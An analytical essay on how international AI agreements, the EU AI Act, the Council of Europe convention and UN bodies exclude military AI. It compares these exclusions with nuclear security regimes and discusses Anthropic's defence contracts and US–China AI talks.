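At Bletchley, governments declared that developers and users should keep AI safe, with no exception for the military. Read literally, the declaration covers military AI, much as the nuclear summit communiqués covered military materials. But leaders at the nuclear summits explicitly affirmed that states must protect the material in their weapons, while the Bletchley signatories wrote nothing comparable about military AI.

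At Seoul, ministers gave an example of a severe risk, a model that could help "non-state actors" make chemical or biological weapons. They did not discuss what a state might do with the same model. In Paris, a smaller group of governments signed a separate declaration on keeping humans in control of AI-enabled weapons. The New Delhi text dealt mainly with civilian topics such as skills.

### Exclusion clauses in European law

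The EU's AI Act has the broadest clause. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity", as reproduced in *Article 2*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army is therefore exempt too. Negotiators settled this wording in the final stage of talks between the EU's institutions, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*.

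The lawmakers' stated reasons concern who has the power to regulate, and they did not claim that military AI was safe. In a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, they cite the EU treaty article that leaves national security to each member state. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, they also call public international law the "more appropriate" framework for military uses. States have not yet agreed on a treaty about military AI, so in practice this leaves those uses to general rules such as the laws of war.

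The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption considerably. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains that a system a company sells for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act. A military system also comes under the Act if the police start using it. The armed forces' own use of a dual-purpose system remains exempt. Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, which the Act covers, so courts may have to decide where the exemption ends.

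The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. The article excludes defence altogether. The European Commission (2025) traces this exclusion to the Council's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of all the Council's work.

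A government that uses the security opt-out must still respect international human rights law and its own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the provision a "blanket exemption" and notes that it covers any type of organisation doing security work. The phrase is a little too strong, since other human rights treaties still bind the government. The provision's weakness is that the convention's own oversight arrangements need not cover the exempt activities. The CPPNM's preamble on military material has the same weakness.

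### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies. A 40-member scientific panel is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Governments and others then discuss the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

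Diplomats tightened the military exclusion with each draft:

- In the second revision, the UN General Assembly text mentioned the "non-military domain" only in passing, while describing an earlier agreement.
- In the third, the UN General Assembly negotiators added that the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes.
- In the fourth, dated 17 July, the UN General Assembly negotiators extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue.

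The UN General Assembly kept the last version in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August. The document limits these activities to "the non‑military domain".

The change between the last two drafts matters in practice because a resolution that merely did not deal with military AI might have left the panel's scientists free to study it. Under the final wording, they can assess how reliably a general-purpose model recognises objects in photographs, but not how often an army's version of the model mistakes civilians for soldiers. The nuclear exclusion was milder in this respect, since the IAEA could still account for South Africa's former weapons material.

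### The separate forum for military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which run alongside the general AI summits. The endorsement figures below come mainly from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by two researchers in Singapore.

| Summit | Outcome document | States endorsing | United States | China |
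|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | Over 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Over 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five countries attended the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 signed the joint declaration that day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Forty had signed by late February, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45. Three of these, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons.

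The REAIM (2026) outcome document commits its signatories to little. Participants "invite" states, companies and others to act, and the verbs vary in strength as they did in the 2010 nuclear Work Plan. The firmest items are to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails and train the people who operate the systems. States are only to "consider" risk assessments before deployment. Although the forum was created to discuss military AI, its document still makes exceptions for national security. States may share information about their policies "where consistent with national security", and explore visits to each other's facilities under the same condition.

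Participants also left out the most consequential proposal before them, a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An expert commission that advised the summits had recommended it. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to set conditions on how they use their arsenals.

Neither the United States nor China has fully explained its refusal to join the declaration on military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate at A Coruña promised to "deepen practical cooperation" with other countries on military AI. It also reports a Beijing Daily journalist's view that the United States refused for strategic reasons. That may be right, but Beijing Daily is an official Chinese newspaper, and the explanation could apply equally to China.

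The United States had earlier led its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it announced at the Hague summit in February 2023 and revised that November. Endorsing states commit to measures such as legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, realistic testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than fifty states have joined, but China and Russia have not. The February version had a paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons decisions, which the American drafters removed in November.

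The UN General Assembly has also taken up military AI, in resolutions that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored in 2024 and 2025 to bring ideas from REAIM to more countries. The resolutions mainly provide for further discussion. In the 2024 *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, members recognised "the importance of promoting dialogue at all levels", and in 2025 they called for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva.

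*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia opposed even the 2025 text, along with a second resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The United Nations recorded 167 votes for the 2025 text and 5 against. The United States delegation explained its opposition by saying it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Because the United States was objecting to the forum, we can infer little about what it would accept elsewhere.

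In a stricter resolution on nuclear command, the Assembly demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and since no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. The United States opposed the resolution even though President Joe Biden and China's Xi Jinping had agreed in private talks in 2024 on almost the same principle, that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

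A third group of states wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty, reports that 156 states voted in November 2025 for a resolution urging negotiators in Geneva to finish the elements of a treaty. Five voted against and eight abstained.

### Why nobody can state the excluded share

Outside analysts could put the military share of weapons-usable material at 83 per cent because HEU and plutonium are physical. Each kilogram is in one place at a time, and its owner can assign it to a civilian or military programme. But a company can run the same AI model for a hospital and an air force at the same time, so the model is both civilian and military.

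Military spending on AI, the computing power armies use and the number of questions they put to a model are all poor measures of danger, because one wrong answer in a nuclear warning centre could matter more than a million summaries of supply reports. The most that a civilian AI agreement could achieve is therefore even harder to estimate than it was for the nuclear summits, where estimates could at least start from tonnes of material.

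Because military and civilian users can share the same AI models, some civilian safeguards carry over to military use automatically, whereas governments had to decide to apply the IAEA's recommendations to their military stocks. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, a defence ministry that later buys it gets a tested model, whether or not any agreement covers defence. The EU AI Act's military exclusion may also leave some safeguards in place, because Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems", while the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI concern "models". A developer that sells a model across Europe could hardly escape those duties by pointing out that an army uses it too.

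The benefit shrinks as soon as someone modifies the model. Tests of the public version do not show how the model will behave with fewer restrictions or when connected to weapons. Overlap also creates a theft risk that nuclear material does not have. If the same weights sit on a company's servers and on a military network, a thief can take either copy, and the company's security promises do not cover the network.

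For systems built only for military use, the exclusion in AI agreements is as complete as the CPPNM's exclusion of military nuclear material. A drone's targeting software or an early-warning system has no civilian customers, so civilian testing does not cover it.

### Claude in American defence work

In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected American agencies. They could use its AI model, Claude, for foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity, but not for weapons design, disinformation campaigns, censorship or malicious cyber operations. That November Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, announced that they would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on a network for secret information.

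In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work only. Anthropic said the models had undergone the same safety testing as other Claude models but would "refuse less" when given classified material. A month later the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Safeguard or rule | Position in American defence work |
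|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety testing | Applied, according to the company |
| Usage policy on foreign intelligence | Waived by contract |
| Usage policy on weapons, disinformation, censorship and cyber operations | Kept under the 2024 terms |
| Refusals involving classified material | Reduced in Claude Gov |
| Seoul commitments of 2024 | No exception for defence customers, but the company judges its own compliance |
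| EU AI Act | Covers the models Anthropic sells in Europe, not American military use |
| UN scientific panel | Cannot examine the military use |

Anthropic's contract with the US defence department did more to restrict military use of Claude than any international agreement, but the department could try to renegotiate it. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day or so of Trump's order.

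The department reasonably argued that American law already governs surveillance and the use of force, and that officials answerable to voters have a better claim than a supplier to decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic answered that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic was a contractor trying to set rules for the government, whereas at the Pantex warhead plant the government sets security rules for a civilian contractor. It tried partly because governments had agreed on so few rules themselves.

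### Whether exclusion was the price of agreement

Defenders of the exclusions can cite February 2026, when the United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña document on military AI and then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on civilian AI. Neither text was legally binding. This suggests that some important countries would not have endorsed the New Delhi text if it had covered military AI. The comparison is imperfect because the A Coruña text was also more specific.

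SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". The UN adopted its terms of reference without a vote once diplomats had tightened the limit on their scope.

But excluding military AI often failed to secure agreement. When the General Assembly later approved the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, the United States still voted against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach".

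A vote in November 2026 was more divided, even though the resolution's drafters had expressly excluded military use. Russia proposed the resolution, on AI and development, with Belarus, North Korea and others. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western governments objected mainly to passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions according to CNews and 47 according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release.

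Leaving national security out of an agreement can lead a state to refuse to sign it. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025 partly because, its government said, the text did not do enough to address the harder questions around national security. Britain meant the threats that AI poses to security, not limits on its own forces.

Critics think the exclusion was too large a concession in any case. In ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, a European civil society group and Stop Killer Robots warn that governments could use intrusive AI whenever they invoke "national security". The objection is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. An army's targeting system is plainly military, but a government can call monitoring protesters either policing or national security, and that label determines whether the AI Act applies.

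The states with the most advanced military AI would also have the most influence by example. If the United States and China decline to promise legal reviews and audit trails for their own forces, smaller countries have less reason to accept similar duties. Brazil and its partners complained of the same double standard at the nuclear summits. Still, this was not a reason to delay the civilian agreements. The AI Act's duties are useful even though they don't bind China's army, and a government that would not sign a text on military AI could not have improved the Act.

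The argument that military exclusions were necessary to reach agreement also justifies less than its defenders sometimes suggest. It explains why negotiators left military AI out of a particular text, but not why the UN panel may not study it, since a scientific summary would not have bound any military.

### Whether the US–China dialogue could reach excluded systems

The United States and China did not join the latest REAIM document, but in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This aim, which the nuclear summits had for bomb material, does not restrict either state's own AI systems.

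After a summit in Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. China's foreign ministry gave much the same account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither side announced an exclusion for military systems, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the governments would share.

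In November Bessent described a wider agenda. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which brought an excluded subject into the talks.

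AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of the principle from Bessent's interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker because a general could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target in it.

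China's published account was even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI rules on the day of the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

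The incident channel looks more promising, because each side has a selfish reason to use it. If an American system accidentally attacks a Chinese network, Washington will want Beijing to know it was an accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them. Such a rule would miss accidents inside the armed forces, which a government would most want to hide.

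The best nuclear precedent is the American programme that paid for security upgrades at Russian military sites. China would get no comparable benefit from the AI dialogue, and the United States does not want to share its lead. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

Even so, the dialogue could cover excluded systems in a limited way if the two governments defined "major military operation" in writing and required their armed forces to report through the channel. They could do both without opening a base or revealing a model's weights. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
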